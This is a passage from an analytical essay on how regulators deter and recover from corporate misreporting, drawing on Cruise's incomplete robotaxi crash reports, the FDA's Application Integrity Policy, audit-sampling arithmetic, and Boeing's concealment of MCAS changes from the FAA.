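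NHTSA's audit of Tesla's late reports, now more than a year old, may be the next test of whether companies are penalized for reporting late. A long delay between the conduct and any penalty also weakens the deterrent, because managers who expect to have changed jobs by then have less reason to care.

### How harsh penalties discourage disclosure

The calculation above leaves out what the company would have lost by reporting honestly. If the regulator would have suspended its cars after a full report too, the suspension doesn't punish concealment. The company loses the same amount whether it reports the incident or is caught hiding it, and if it hides the incident, it might not be caught.

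Suppose a full report would cost a company $10 million in repairs and lost business. If it conceals the fault and the regulator finds out, it loses the same $10 million and pays an extra penalty for the concealment. Writing p for the chance of detection, honesty is the cheaper choice only if the extra penalty is larger than

$10 million × (1 − p) / p

| Chance of detection | Extra penalty needed |
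|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million |
| 25% | $30 million |
| 50% | $10 million |
| 80% | $2.5 million |
| 95% | $0.5 million |

Penalties the size of Cruise's would be enough to deter misreporting only if the chance of detection were above about 83 per cent. A regulator that suspends every company after a serious crash, whatever the company says about it, therefore gives companies a strong reason to hide them. Raising the chance of detection from 25 to 50 per cent cuts the necessary penalty by two-thirds.

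An agency can reward a carmaker's honesty by reducing its punishment, such as the size of a fine or how long it must wait before reapplying for a permit, but it can't leave a dangerous car on the road. The FAA's distinction between punitive and remedial sanctions is useful here because only the punitive ones can be reduced as a reward.

Daily fines are meant to hurry companies along, but without a discount for coming forward, they can similarly discourage a company that is already late from correcting a report. If a company discovers that a report it filed 90 days ago was wrong, and the fine is $7,500 a day, correcting the report now costs $675,000. Staying silent for another 90 days doubles the fine to $1.35 million, but with a 20 per cent chance of detection, the average cost is only $270,000. US law makes some allowance for this problem by exempting corrected reports from criminal penalties,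 and NHTSA did so by releasing Cruise from further civil fines.

### Paying companies to come forward

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an agency can charge offenders who report themselves a lower but certain penalty, about equal to the average penalty for staying silent, without weakening deterrence.

For example, the fine for a violation might be $4 million and the agency might catch a quarter of violators, so a violator's expected fine is $1 million. If the agency charges slightly less than $1 million to anyone who comes forward, violators have a reason to report, yet breaking the rule is hardly more attractive than before. The agency doesn't have to investigate those who confess. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking the full $4 million.

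The penalty reduction for self-reporting can't be a full waiver, since companies would then have less reason to avoid the violation itself. It also has to depend on reporting before the agency finds out, because a company that expects the same terms afterwards may as well wait.

Cruise's credit from prosecutors was of the late kind. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said that Cruise promptly disclosed its internal investigation and offered to cooperate, but only after learning that the government had opened an investigation of its own. Prosecutors then credited the company with

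- investigating itself thoroughly and publishing the findings;
- pointing out issues and facts likely to interest the government;
- giving presentations that included information the government could not otherwise have obtained;
- sharing some legally privileged documents under a limited waiver;
- making witnesses available for interview;
- improving its operations and ensuring that employees identified as responsible no longer worked there.

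Officials attributed the relatively light punishment to the internal investigation and the offer of cooperation, according to Courthouse News. Glidden had asked Mason for similar treatment in February, telling him that Cruise would "like to get credit" for its work. There is a good case for such credit, because it saves investigators time and gives a company already under investigation a reason to open its files. But it gives a company whose false report nobody has noticed much less reason to do so.

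In 2015, General Motors forfeited $900 million under the same kind of agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors* (2015). It admitted failing to disclose a defective ignition switch to NHTSA and misleading consumers about it, and had by then acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. The forfeiture was 1,800 times Cruise's criminal fine, for a much deadlier case. It did not prevent Cruise, which General Motors controlled, from filing a false report eight years later. General Motors did press Cruise to include the dragging in its November report, perhaps because the 2015 case had made it more careful, but that is a guess and there are other possible reasons.

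### San Francisco's objections to the CPUC settlement

San Francisco asked the commission not to approve Cruise's settlement as submitted. In comments dated 29 February 2024, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) wrote that the two reports Cruise had commissioned were not an accurate or complete account of the crash or its aftermath. The city particularly objected to Quinn Emanuel citing the 3 October meeting with city officials as evidence that Cruise had acted in good faith.

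The city wanted the commission to develop its own view of the facts, either by gathering more information and changing the settlement or by holding the hearing it had first planned. The city objected that Cruise had promised more data without saying whether the public could see it. It also objected that the offer set no standard for handing over complete video and audio, which the city considered the best evidence of whether a company's account was accurate. The offer was out of date as well, because Cruise had written it before Quinn Emanuel finished its report. It contained neither an account of the crash nor the admissions Cruise had made at the February hearing.

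News coverage described this as a call for an independent investigation, but the commission approved the settlement without one. Mason reasoned that settling would let staff "devote their resources to Cruise's regulatory oversight" instead of potentially long litigation. This is an odd argument from him, because he had rejected much the same one from Cruise in February. He said then that he did not expect the litigation to be protracted, since the facts were "pretty much straightforward".

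There was still a reasonable case for settling. Cruise had agreed to the top daily rate and accepted that it should have disclosed the dragging, and the commission did not need to prove intent. A hearing might not have changed the verdict or the fine, unless the commission had used the other penalty sections. But it would have produced sworn testimony about who knew what, and a finding from the commission itself. Those would have been more useful to the regulator than the extra $37,500 that Mason had obtained through his questions. Instead the commission relied on a law firm that Cruise was paying and that had represented General Motors in other matters.

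The data terms were weak too. Local News Matters called two of Cruise's three concessions "vaporous" because they covered information that the commission could have obtained by asking. Glidden defended them on the grounds that Cruise would now send the information unprompted. After the events of October 2023, this had some value, but not much, because a company that volunteers documents still decides what goes into them.

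### Who pays inside the company

Autoblog (2024) reported that Cruise dismissed nine executives, including its chief operating officer and its chief legal and policy officer. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and another co-founder, Dan Kan, resigned. Prosecutors counted the departure of the responsible employees in the company's favour, but charged only the company. NHTSA's release from civil fines also covered Cruise's current and former directors, officers and employees.

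A company can dismiss people quickly, without proving a case in court. However, it chooses whom to dismiss, and its choice may reflect embarrassment as much as fault. Cruise could fairly hold its chief legal officer responsible for an office that left federal crash reports to a paralegal, even if he did not know about the dragging at first. Poor oversight is a different failing from deciding to conceal something, and a regulator cannot tell from a dismissal which of the two it was for.

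Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes individuals criminally liable. It creates three levels of offence, each of which can also lead to a fine.

| Section | Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Giving false or misleading answers to an official demand for information, or failing to answer | 2 years |
| 24 | Giving false safety information, or withholding safety information that the law requires | 5 years |
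| 25 | Committing a section 24 offence, where someone later dies or suffers serious injury in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned of | 14 years |

Information is relevant to safety if it would change a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Prosecutors do not have to show that a company meant to mislead anyone. To avoid conviction, the company must prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Destroying or altering information is also an offence under section 24, but there prosecutors must show an intention to keep accurate information from the government.

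A company can't go to prison, so the prison terms matter mainly because two further sections make individuals liable. Regulations may require a company to nominate someone, with their consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24, the nominated person commits it too, unless they can prove that they took every reasonable precaution. A senior manager is liable only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

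If these rules had applied to Cruise's 1-day report, attention would have shifted from the paralegal to a nominated executive. The dragging would easily have met the relevance test, and the executive would have had to explain what they did to make sure the report was complete. Saying "I did not know" would not have been enough without evidence of checking. The 14-year offence would not have covered the woman's injuries, because she suffered them before Cruise filed anything. It might have applied if another Cruise car had dragged somebody a week later.

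This design deals with the carelessness that ordinary deterrence misses, because it gives one named person a strong motive to read the report before it goes out. It could also make companies defensive. An executive who faces prison may insist that lawyers approve every sentence, or may bury the important fact among dozens of trivial ones to avoid being accused of omitting something. The discouraging effect on corrections also applies here, and is stronger, because the person deciding whether to admit an old error may be the one who would be charged.

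None of this had been tested by the summer of 2026, because the offences were not yet in force. The official text still marked them as prospective on 12 June. Another part of the Act, on permits for automated passenger services, took effect on 15 May, but without its section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary from late July, explains that much of the remaining framework depends on further regulations. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. It has already opened a pilot scheme for self-driving taxis and buses, and the first passenger services are expected before the end of 2026. Robotaxis may therefore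 carry passengers in Britain before these offences apply to the companies that run them.

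## What must a company prove before a regulator relies on it again?

Neither paying a fine nor fixing the product shows that a company's next report will be complete. In its suspension order of 24 October 2023, the California DMV told Cruise to stop driverless testing until it showed that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension. The department also sent eight questions that Cruise had to answer before it could be considered for reinstatement. Some were about how the car had behaved, and others were about how Cruise had dealt with officials.

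### The DMV's eight questions

The table follows the summary in Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise filed with the CPUC in January 2024.

| The DMV asked Cruise for | Concerns |
|---|---|
| A root cause analysis of the crash, explaining why it happened | Vehicle |
| Any changes made since, and a demonstration of how Cruise had tested and validated them | Vehicle |
| Changes to safety procedures and hazard analysis for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users | Vehicle |
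| Updated training to match those changes | Vehicle |
| A detailed explanation of why Cruise did not at first share complete and unedited incident data | Reporting |
| Any changes in procedure for providing such data | Reporting |
| A full analysis of whether the car's movement after its first stop was an unreasonable risk to safety | Vehicle |
| Everything Cruise had given NHTSA for its investigation | Both |

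The five vehicle questions follow the usual steps of an engineering repair, and the DMV could check most of the answers by experiment. For example, it could ask Cruise to run the new software with a dummy trapped under the car and see whether the car stayed still.

An experiment can't show why people failed to mention something. The answer depends on what they knew and intended, and the DMV had to get it from Cruise, which had left the fact out. A description of new procedures is easier to verify, but a procedure can look sound on paper and still fail during a real incident. The request for NHTSA's materials was the most useful of the three for testing Cruise's honesty, because the DMV could compare what Cruise had told the two agencies and ask NHTSA whether anything was missing.

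None of the eight questions concerned earlier crashes, which was a large gap if one serious omission gives a regulator reason to doubt the reports already on file. The summary also gives no standard for a satisfactory answer, such as how many tests the new software had to pass. The DMV could therefore reject a weak answer, but Cruise could not tell in advance how much evidence would be enough.

### What the two federal settlements required

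NHTSA's consent order of September 2024 addressed the old reports that the DMV had not covered. Cruise had reviewed them all and amended four that were incomplete. But Cruise did the review itself, and the order does not give the total number of reports, so readers cannot tell from the order whether four was a large share.

NHTSA meant the order's non-financial terms to improve Cruise's compliance with the law and increase oversight of its safety practices. Only one term dealt directly with how Cruise wrote crash reports. It required the company to submit a corrective action plan within 60 days, describing its improvements in procedures, training and practices. The plan had to promote "objective reporting", with facts presented so as to describe what the driving system did. If NHTSA sent reasonable comments, Cruise had 30 days to revise the plan.

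The other terms mostly required regular reports, which Cruise had to file every 90 days, or every 60 if NHTSA preferred.

| Subject | What Cruise had to report | How NHTSA could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Vehicles, miles driven and mode of operation, for each zip code | To estimate how many crash reports to expect |
| Software | A summary of each material update expected to affect driving | To see whether incidents changed after an update |
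| Traffic violations | Citations, and material violations that Cruise observed itself | To find dangerous driving that caused no crash |
| Safety metrics | The measures, thresholds and benchmarks Cruise used to judge its own safety | To hold Cruise to limits it had set in advance |

These reports were mainly about the cars, but NHTSA could also use them to check whether crash reports were missing. Suppose a fleet usually reports 20 crashes per million miles, then reports only eight in the next million. Either the driving has improved a lot or some reports are missing. If the software log lists no major update in that period, missing reports are the more likely explanation. NHTSA does not collect mileage from every company under the Standing General Order, so it could not run this check on Cruise's competitors.

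The violations that Cruise itself observed mattered because police could not always cite a driverless car. Its safety benchmarks had to include those it must meet before expanding and any that would make it reduce its operations. A company that has put such a limit in writing can't easily decide after a bad month that the limit was too strict.

Cruise also had to meet NHTSA within 30 days and then every 90 days, and it said representatives of General Motors would attend. It had to submit a final compliance report 90 days before the order's two-year term was due to end. NHTSA could extend the order by up to a year if it gave written reasons. The order did not require an outsider to check what Cruise submitted, though NHTSA kept its ordinary powers to investigate.

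NHTSA investigated how Cruise vehicles behaved around pedestrians separately from how the company reported incidents. That investigation was still open when the two sides settled over the reporting, and NHTSA later closed it, citing Cruise's recall. A recall can end a defect investigation because the agency can identify the fault and the remedy. The reporting had no single fix, which is presumably why NHTSA chose two years of supervision.

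The deferred prosecution agreement of November 2024 was to run for three years, more than a year beyond the consent order's basic term. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise had to cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on its progress every year. The office's announcement mentions no independent monitor to check compliance and report to the authorities, so prosecutors would learn how the programme was working mainly from Cruise. Cruise had a strong reason to be truthful because prosecutors could revive the criminal charge, but they could act on a false annual report only if someone discovered it.

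### What Quinn Emanuel told Cruise to change

Quinn Emanuel's recommendations were more practical than the settlements, because the firm had traced how each report and briefing went wrong.

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A chief safety officer or senior engineer, and a regulatory lawyer, approve every report | A paralegal had the main responsibility, with little oversight from lawyers |
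| File amended reports promptly when new material facts emerge | The 10-day report said there were no updates, and the dragging appeared only in November |
| Create a small regulatory team from several departments, reporting to the chief executive and overseen by the board | Different teams prepared for different meetings, and nobody was in charge |
| Keep a small crisis team in place until the crisis is over | The crisis team was too large and lacked authority, and leaders disbanded it less than 24 hours after the crash |
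| Rewrite the incident procedure and employ trained investigators | Headquarters did not promptly get the contractor's evidence from the scene or question the remote operators |
| Train managers and staff in what regulators require | Lawyers misunderstood the request for post-crash details, and some staff saw regulators as opponents |

The double approval is the most useful of these, mainly because it includes an engineer. Two lawyers had already received the draft of the 1-day report and did not add the dragging, so a lawyer's approval alone might have changed nothing. An engineer who had studied the car's movements would have been more likely to notice that the narrative ended too early. But the approval helps only if both people compare the draft with the full video before they sign. That would have been a rush with a one-day deadline, but the present five-day limit for serious crashes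 leaves a company little excuse for skipping the comparison.

A company can amend a filed report promptly only if someone notices that it is out of date. Before the 10-day report, Cruise's paralegal asked colleagues for updates but misunderstood a reply about the pedestrian's condition. A better routine would be to have an engineer compare the filed narrative with the latest evidence and check whether every sentence is still true and whether anything important is missing.

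Two people can sign an incomplete report in good faith if the evidence never reaches them. To improve evidence gathering, Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise hire its investigators, perhaps former police officers, as employees rather than contractors, so that it could train and supervise them properly.

Quinn Emanuel also suggested that Cruise hire former high-level state and federal officials. These officials might know what agencies expect, but they could also improve Cruise's relations with the agencies without making its reports more complete. The firm proposed only measures internal to Cruise and did not recommend that an outsider recheck the company's older reports or audit its new ones.

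### How the FDA treats a company whose data it doubts

California and NHTSA worked out Cruise's terms case by case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a written procedure for this problem since 1991. The FDA relies heavily on companies' test results when deciding whether they may sell drugs and medical devices. A congressional investigation of the generic drug industry began in 1988, and the FDA later counted eleven companies that had falsified data in their applications. Four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities from such companies. The FDA responded with *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), now commonly called the Application Integrity Policy. When it announced the policy, the FDA described the corrective actions as a way for companies to "restore FDA's confidence in their integrity".

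The FDA's staff manual, *Application Integrity Policy*, counts an omission as an untrue statement. It also lets the agency act on a pattern of errors caused by incompetence, negligence or a lack of proper procedures. The FDA therefore does not have to settle whether anyone meant to deceive it, a question that took up much of the Cruise inquiry. But it normally needs evidence of a pattern or practice that casts serious doubt on the data, usually in at least two applications. Staff must also decide in writing that an untrue statement was material.

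The procedure then runs roughly as follows.

1. The FDA investigates how far the problem extends and which applications it may have affected.
2. It writes to the company and suspends scientific review of those applications. The company has ten days to say what it intends to do with each one.
3. The company reviews its past submissions with the help of qualified outside consultants, who look for every wrongful act. FDA staff assess the audit plan. The consultants' reports should go to the FDA at the same time as to the company, so that the agency can verify them.
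4. The company identifies everyone who was or may have been involved, and removes them from any real authority over matters the FDA regulates.
5. It withdraws applications that contain unreliable data. To replace false data, it must submit a new application that identifies what was false in the old one, and its most senior responsible official must certify the new version.
6. The same official signs a commitment to a corrective action plan, which covers controls, training, ethics and discipline and puts a named senior manager in charge.
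7. The FDA inspects the company again. Inspectors look for "positive evidence" that the data are reliable, such as working management controls and records that corroborate each other.
8. The agency lifts the policy from all the affected applications together and resumes normal review. It does not promise to approve any of them.

A companion guide, FDA's *Points to Consider for Internal Reviews and Corrective Action Operating Plans* (1991), deals with the third and sixth steps.

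The order of the FDA's steps is the most useful thing for other regulators to copy. FDA scientists do not judge whether a drug works while they doubt the data. The DMV put its questions about the car and the reporting in one list and did not say which answers it would check first. But Cruise's root cause analysis depended on Cruise's logs. A regulator following the FDA's order would confirm that the logs were complete before considering what they implied about the software.

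The rule against amending false applications is also stricter than anything in the Cruise settlements. NHTSA let Cruise amend its four older reports, which makes sense for crash reports because an agency wants the corrected facts as soon as possible. The agency should also keep the original versions so it can see what the company had left out.

As exceptions to the policy, the FDA can continue reviewing products that patients badly need or that have a sole supplier, as well as reports of harm from products already on sale. The policy therefore applies mainly to evidence a company submits to support its own applications. A robotaxi regulator could likewise read every crash report from a suspended company but refuse to accept the company's safety statistics as grounds for a larger fleet.

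Restoration can be slow. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* records both the addition and removal of four companies. Diagnostic Products Corporation spent about 18 months on the list, PLUS Orthopedics nearly three and a half years, Applied Biotech just over five years and Hill Dermaceuticals just over ten. Eleven firms remained after its December 2021 revision, including five that the FDA believed had gone out of business. Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in India had been on the list since February 2009. These periods include any time the companies wasted, so they do not measure how fast the agency works. They do suggest that two years, the basic term of Cruise's consent order, is a fairly short time to settle doubts about a company's data.

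The FDA still makes findings of this kind. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) describes letters in which the FDA told three firms that it could not rely on the quality and integrity of their study data. Lachman adds that a company applying to the FDA is responsible for the accuracy of its data even if a third party produced them. The same principle would suit robotaxi companies. Contractors were the first to see signs that the Cruise car had dragged someone, and Cruise was responsible for including their evidence in its report.

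### Who should investigate

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October 2023, the day after the suspension. The firm's clients were Cruise, GM Cruise Holdings and General Motors. It gave the Cruise and General Motors boards spoken updates as it worked. It did not interview any regulators, so it reconstructed disputed meetings mainly from one side's memories and messages.

Smith also noticed that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length, but said nothing about those at General Motors and almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. The firm said Cruise added the dragging to its November report "at the urging of GM", but didn't name anyone or quote a message. GM's urging was one of the more important events in the case, because someone with influence over Cruise insisted on a fuller account. Readers can't tell who that was, or when General Motors first learned what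 the earlier reports had left out.

Smith also objected to the heavy redactions in the technical analysis by Exponent, a consultancy Smith described as known for working with defendants. Even the number of cameras on the car was blacked out. Smith accepted that some of the hidden details may have been valuable to competitors, but called the redactions "certainly not the mark of a trustworthy company". That criticism is fair where the public is concerned, but it matters less for regulators if they can obtain the full version.

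Exponent inspected the car, reviewed video, maintenance records and Cruise's own root cause analysis, and met Cruise engineers many times. Its review had a different limitation, because it relied on information that Cruise provided and said it could not guarantee that this was accurate or complete. Neither firm examined Cruise's wider safety practices, so the two reports left a regulator without an outside opinion on whether Cruise was generally good at keeping its cars safe. Koopman argues that the crash revealed problems in those practices that went well beyond compliance.

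The case for inquiries like these is still strong. Quinn Emanuel finished in three months, with what it called unlimited access to Cruise's employees and documents. An agency would have had to negotiate for much of that material, and could not normally demand legally privileged documents. Smith credited the firm with finding "compelling details" and with investigating Cruise's statements to the press, which did not appear to be part of its original instructions. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for the investigation, as other prosecutors had done in 2015 for General Motors' internal investigation.

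A regulator can also trust some findings more than others. A law firm has little reason to invent failures by the clients who pay it, so Quinn Emanuel's account of absent leaders and an unsupervised paralegal is fairly convincing. Its conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead was more convenient for those clients. The firm may have reached it honestly, but a regulator should want to see the evidence before relying on that conclusion.

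The monitor whom prosecutors imposed on General Motors in 2015, after the company concealed the defective ignition switch, was more independent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) includes the agreement that set out the job. Prosecutors had to consult General Motors and try to find a candidate both sides accepted, but could choose alone if that failed. The monitor could not be a former employee of the company or anyone who had opposed it in a legal proceeding. The monitor could read any relevant internal record that was not privileged, interview staff and attend meetings. Employees could contact the monitor anonymously by telephone, and the company could not penalise them for doing so. General Motors had to adopt the monitor's recommendations unless it objected and prosecutors agreed with the objection.

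| Investigator | Who chose it | Who received its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn Emanuel | Cruise and General Motors | Its clients, then the CPUC and the public |
| Exponent | Cruise | Cruise and Quinn Emanuel, then the public in redacted form |
| Outside consultant under the FDA policy | The company, with FDA staff assessing the audit plan | The company and the FDA at the same time |
| General Motors' monitor | Prosecutors, after consulting the company | Prosecutors and the company, at least every four months |

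The company under investigation paid, or would normally pay, in all four cases, so payment alone does not explain the differences in independence. Independence depends more on whether the company can choose or dismiss the investigator, and whether it sees the findings before the authorities do. The FDA's arrangement is a sensible compromise, because the company can pick consultants who understand its business but can't soften their reports before the agency reads them.

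Monitors have limits. The one at General Motors could review how the company corrected earlier safety statements and how it ran recalls, but not whether its decisions under NHTSA's rules were right. The monitor reported to prosecutors, not to NHTSA, the agency General Motors had withheld information from. The agreement did not guarantee that NHTSA would see the monitor's reports, though General Motors could choose to share them and prosecutors could ask it to. This arrangement does little to help the regulator judge the company's next filing, though it may be adequate for enforcing a criminal settlement.

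A monitor is also expensive. One lawyer working full time at $1,000 an hour would cost about $2 million a year, roughly as much as Cruise's three penalties combined. For a small company, an audit of its reports may be a better use of the money.

### How many clean records are enough?

An auditor who checks a random sample of records and finds no errors has not shown that the rest are perfect. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean audit, set this chance at 5 per cent:

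(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 100 randomly chosen reports are all complete, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of all reports are incomplete. If the rate were higher, an audit of that size would nearly always have found at least one incomplete report.

| Records checked, no errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
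| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the audit of 100 finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7 per cent. The auditor must also compare each report with the original video and logs to tell whether it is incomplete. An auditor who misses half of all omissions needs twice as many records to support the same conclusion. The regulator should choose the sample, because the company could leave out the reports it was worried about.

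A purely random sample can miss omissions in reports of severe crashes. Suppose a company has filed 1,000 reports, 20 of them about severe crashes, and has left material facts out of five of those 20. A random sample of 100 has about a 59 per cent chance of missing all five. A regulator should therefore check every report of a severe crash and use random sampling for the minor ones.

This calculation limits the error rate, whatever caused the errors. A regulator may also want to know how likely it is that the company is still concealing things. In the earlier example, one serious omission raised that chance to 61 per cent. Honest companies filed complete reports 98 per cent of the time and concealing companies 40 per cent. Each report that the regulator verifies as complete therefore multiplies the odds of concealment by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41. After n such reports:

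odds of concealment = (0.61 / 0.39) × (0.40 / 0.98)ⁿ

Four complete reports bring the chance that the company is still concealing incidents down to about 4 per cent. That seems a quick recovery, and it depends on the doubtful assumption that a dishonest company reports no better when watched. A company that has just been caught knows that officials are reading its reports closely, so even a dishonest one will behave better for a while. If a concealing company files complete reports 90 per cent of the time under watch, each complete report is much weaker evidence of honesty.

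| Verified complete reports | Chance of concealment, if concealing companies file 40% complete | Chance of concealment, if they file 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 61% |
| 1 | 39% | 59% |
| 2 | 21% | 57% |
| 4 | 4% | 53% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 40% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 22% |
| 40 | under 0.1% | 5% |

The regulator now needs about 40 verified reports instead of four. It can't reasonably demand that all 40 be perfect, because an honest company that omits something from 2 per cent of its reports has a 55 per cent chance of at least one omission in 40. On the same figures, one omission while the company is being monitored multiplies the odds of concealment by five, and it takes about 19 more complete reports to bring the odds back down. The regulator should be more lenient when a company finds and corrects its own mistake before the auditor arrives, since a concealing company would be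 less likely to do so.

Forty new reports may also be hard to obtain, because a suspended fleet has few crashes and nobody wants it to have 40 serious ones. The company wrote its old reports before it knew anyone would check them, so they are better evidence, and the 40 per cent figure is more realistic for them than the 90 per cent one. If the regulator compares four old reports of serious crashes with the original data and finds them all complete, it may learn about as much as it would from 40 new ones. It must use the versions first filed, not later amendments. This is a good argument for auditing past submissions, as the FDA does, and for having someone other than Cruise recheck the reports Cruise reviewed itself.

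Random checks can extend the period in which a company is watched. If officials tell a company that they will compare one report in ten with the raw data, without saying which, it has a reason to take care over all ten. Officials can keep checking at that rate after formal supervision ends, when a dishonest company would otherwise start misreporting again.

Reports that nobody verifies prove almost nothing, however many there are. An incomplete report can look complete to an official who has not seen the video, so companies that disclose everything and companies that don't both appear to file good reports. Cruise's consent order called for about eight reports on each of four subjects over two years, or about 32 in all. If NHTSA had begun with a 61 per cent suspicion of the company and read every report without checking any against other records, it would have had reason to end with about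 the same suspicion.

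## Have companies regained regulators' trust after misleading them?

Boeing and the British utility Severn Trent Water both regained some of their regulators' trust, but it took years and each ran into further trouble. Cruise did not regain its regulators' trust before its owner, General Motors, ended the robotaxi business. California's suspension was still in force at the time, so nobody knows whether Cruise would eventually have satisfied the state.

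| | Cruise | Boeing | Severn Trent Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled its regulator about | What a car did after a crash | When a flight-control function could operate | Leaks, bad debts and customer service |
| What the authorities withdrew | Permits for driverless cars in California | Authority to certify finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft | No licence, though they cut its prices and fined it |
| What they checked | The DMV's eight questions, unresolved when the business closed | Production quality | Performance against targets, and the company's own investigation |
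| What they gave back | Nothing | Shared authority in September 2025, full authority in July 2026 | Nothing formal |
| How long it took | Business closed after 13 and a half months | More than six years for the 737 MAX, about four for the 787 | Five years from exposure to an industry award |

### Cruise's attempted return

Cruise started again in April 2024 with people driving its cars around Phoenix to map the streets. In May it let the software drive there with a safety driver at the wheel, and by June it was doing the same in Dallas and Houston. In September it returned to the San Francisco Bay Area with a few human-driven mapping cars in Mountain View and Sunnyvale, and planned to follow them with up to five self-driving cars with safety drivers.

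None of these steps required a regulator to trust Cruise again. Mapping streets by hand-driven car requires only a licensed driver. Cruise had stopped work in Arizona and Texas voluntarily, and the California DMV had left its permit for supervised testing in place. A safety driver also removes much of the danger that had worried the DMV, because the driver would probably notice if the car ran someone over.

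When the California DMV suspended the permits that Cruise needed for its business, it said there was no set time for a suspension. The CPUC issued its own order, which KQED reported covered all rides for members of the public, paid or unpaid. The CPUC's undated list, *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, shows all three of Cruise's passenger permits as suspended, including the one for carrying passengers with a safety driver in the car.

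On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and use the technology for driver assistance in personal cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. California had not restored Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise no longer had a robotaxi service that could use them.

The closure also came too early for the two federal settlements to show much. NHTSA's consent order was about ten weeks old. By then, Cruise should have met with the agency and submitted its plan for better reporting, but the first of its regular reports on mileage, software and traffic violations was probably not due until late December. The order's basic two-year term ran to about the end of September 2026, and the deferred prosecution agreement's three years run to November 2027. It is unclear whether the authorities released the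 company from either early. Even full compliance would prove little, because Cruise would have no robotaxi crashes to report after taking its robotaxis off the road.

General Motors gave up on Cruise before it was clear whether the company could regain California regulators' trust. The case therefore doesn't show that California would have kept refusing Cruise, or that Cruise's reporting reforms had failed. It also doesn't show that misreporting destroyed the company, because Cruise was losing so much money before the suspension that General Motors might have given up anyway.

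The suspension must have made that decision easier, though. At the rate Cruise was losing money in the third quarter of 2023, 13 and a half months would have cost more than $3 billion, although the real figure was presumably lower after the cuts at Cruise. A company can plan for a long suspension if it knows when the suspension will end, but Cruise had to keep spending without a published standard for reinstatement or a date by which regulators would decide.

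### What Boeing hid about MCAS

Boeing misled the FAA, the US aviation regulator, while seeking approval for a new aircraft, before any accident had happened. The case involves certification rather than incident reporting, but the FAA depended on Boeing's account much as a regulator depends on a company's incident reports.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they made its nose tend to pitch up in a sharp high-speed turn, a test manoeuvre that airline passengers would not normally experience. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing admitted in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice that MCAS at first worked only in this manoeuvre, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended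 the range down to 0.2, so that MCAS could operate at nearly any speed the aircraft flew, including around take-off and landing.

Boeing disclosed the change to the FAA group that decided whether the aircraft was airworthy. It did not tell the Aircraft Evaluation Group, a separate FAA group that decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. In August 2016 that group provisionally chose a level of training that pilots could complete on a computer or tablet in a few hours.

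Boeing wanted that decision to stand. A stricter one could have forced airlines to train their pilots in full-flight simulators, which would have made the aircraft less attractive to buyers. In 2014, one of Boeing's technical pilots had written that nothing must jeopardise the lower level of training.

Boeing's deception began with a statement that was true when it was made. In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn, but it later changed the design. On 15 November 2016 the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator, and told a colleague in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither of them corrected the earlier statement. A week later Boeing returned the training group's draft report and proposed deleting mention of MCAS, on the grounds that it operated outside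 normal flight. The chief technical pilot repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA published its report that July without mentioning MCAS.

This is a much clearer failure to correct the record than Cruise's 10-day report, because the people responsible for informing the training group knew exactly what it had misunderstood. It also shows how little it helps for a company to tell only some officials the truth. Two groups within one agency had different accounts of the same software, and apparently nobody compared them.

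Two 737 MAX planes crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling on petitions from victims' families, attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. The technical defect and the misreporting are hard to separate, because a safer MCAS might have made the omission harmless, and an honest account might have led the FAA to require training that prepared pilots for MCAS.

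### A prosecution agreement without a monitor

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and suspended the charge for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including compensation of $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. The remaining $243.6 million was a fine equal to what Boeing had saved on simulator training, by its own cost estimate. Prosecutors could have asked for a fine twice as large under the sentencing guidelines.

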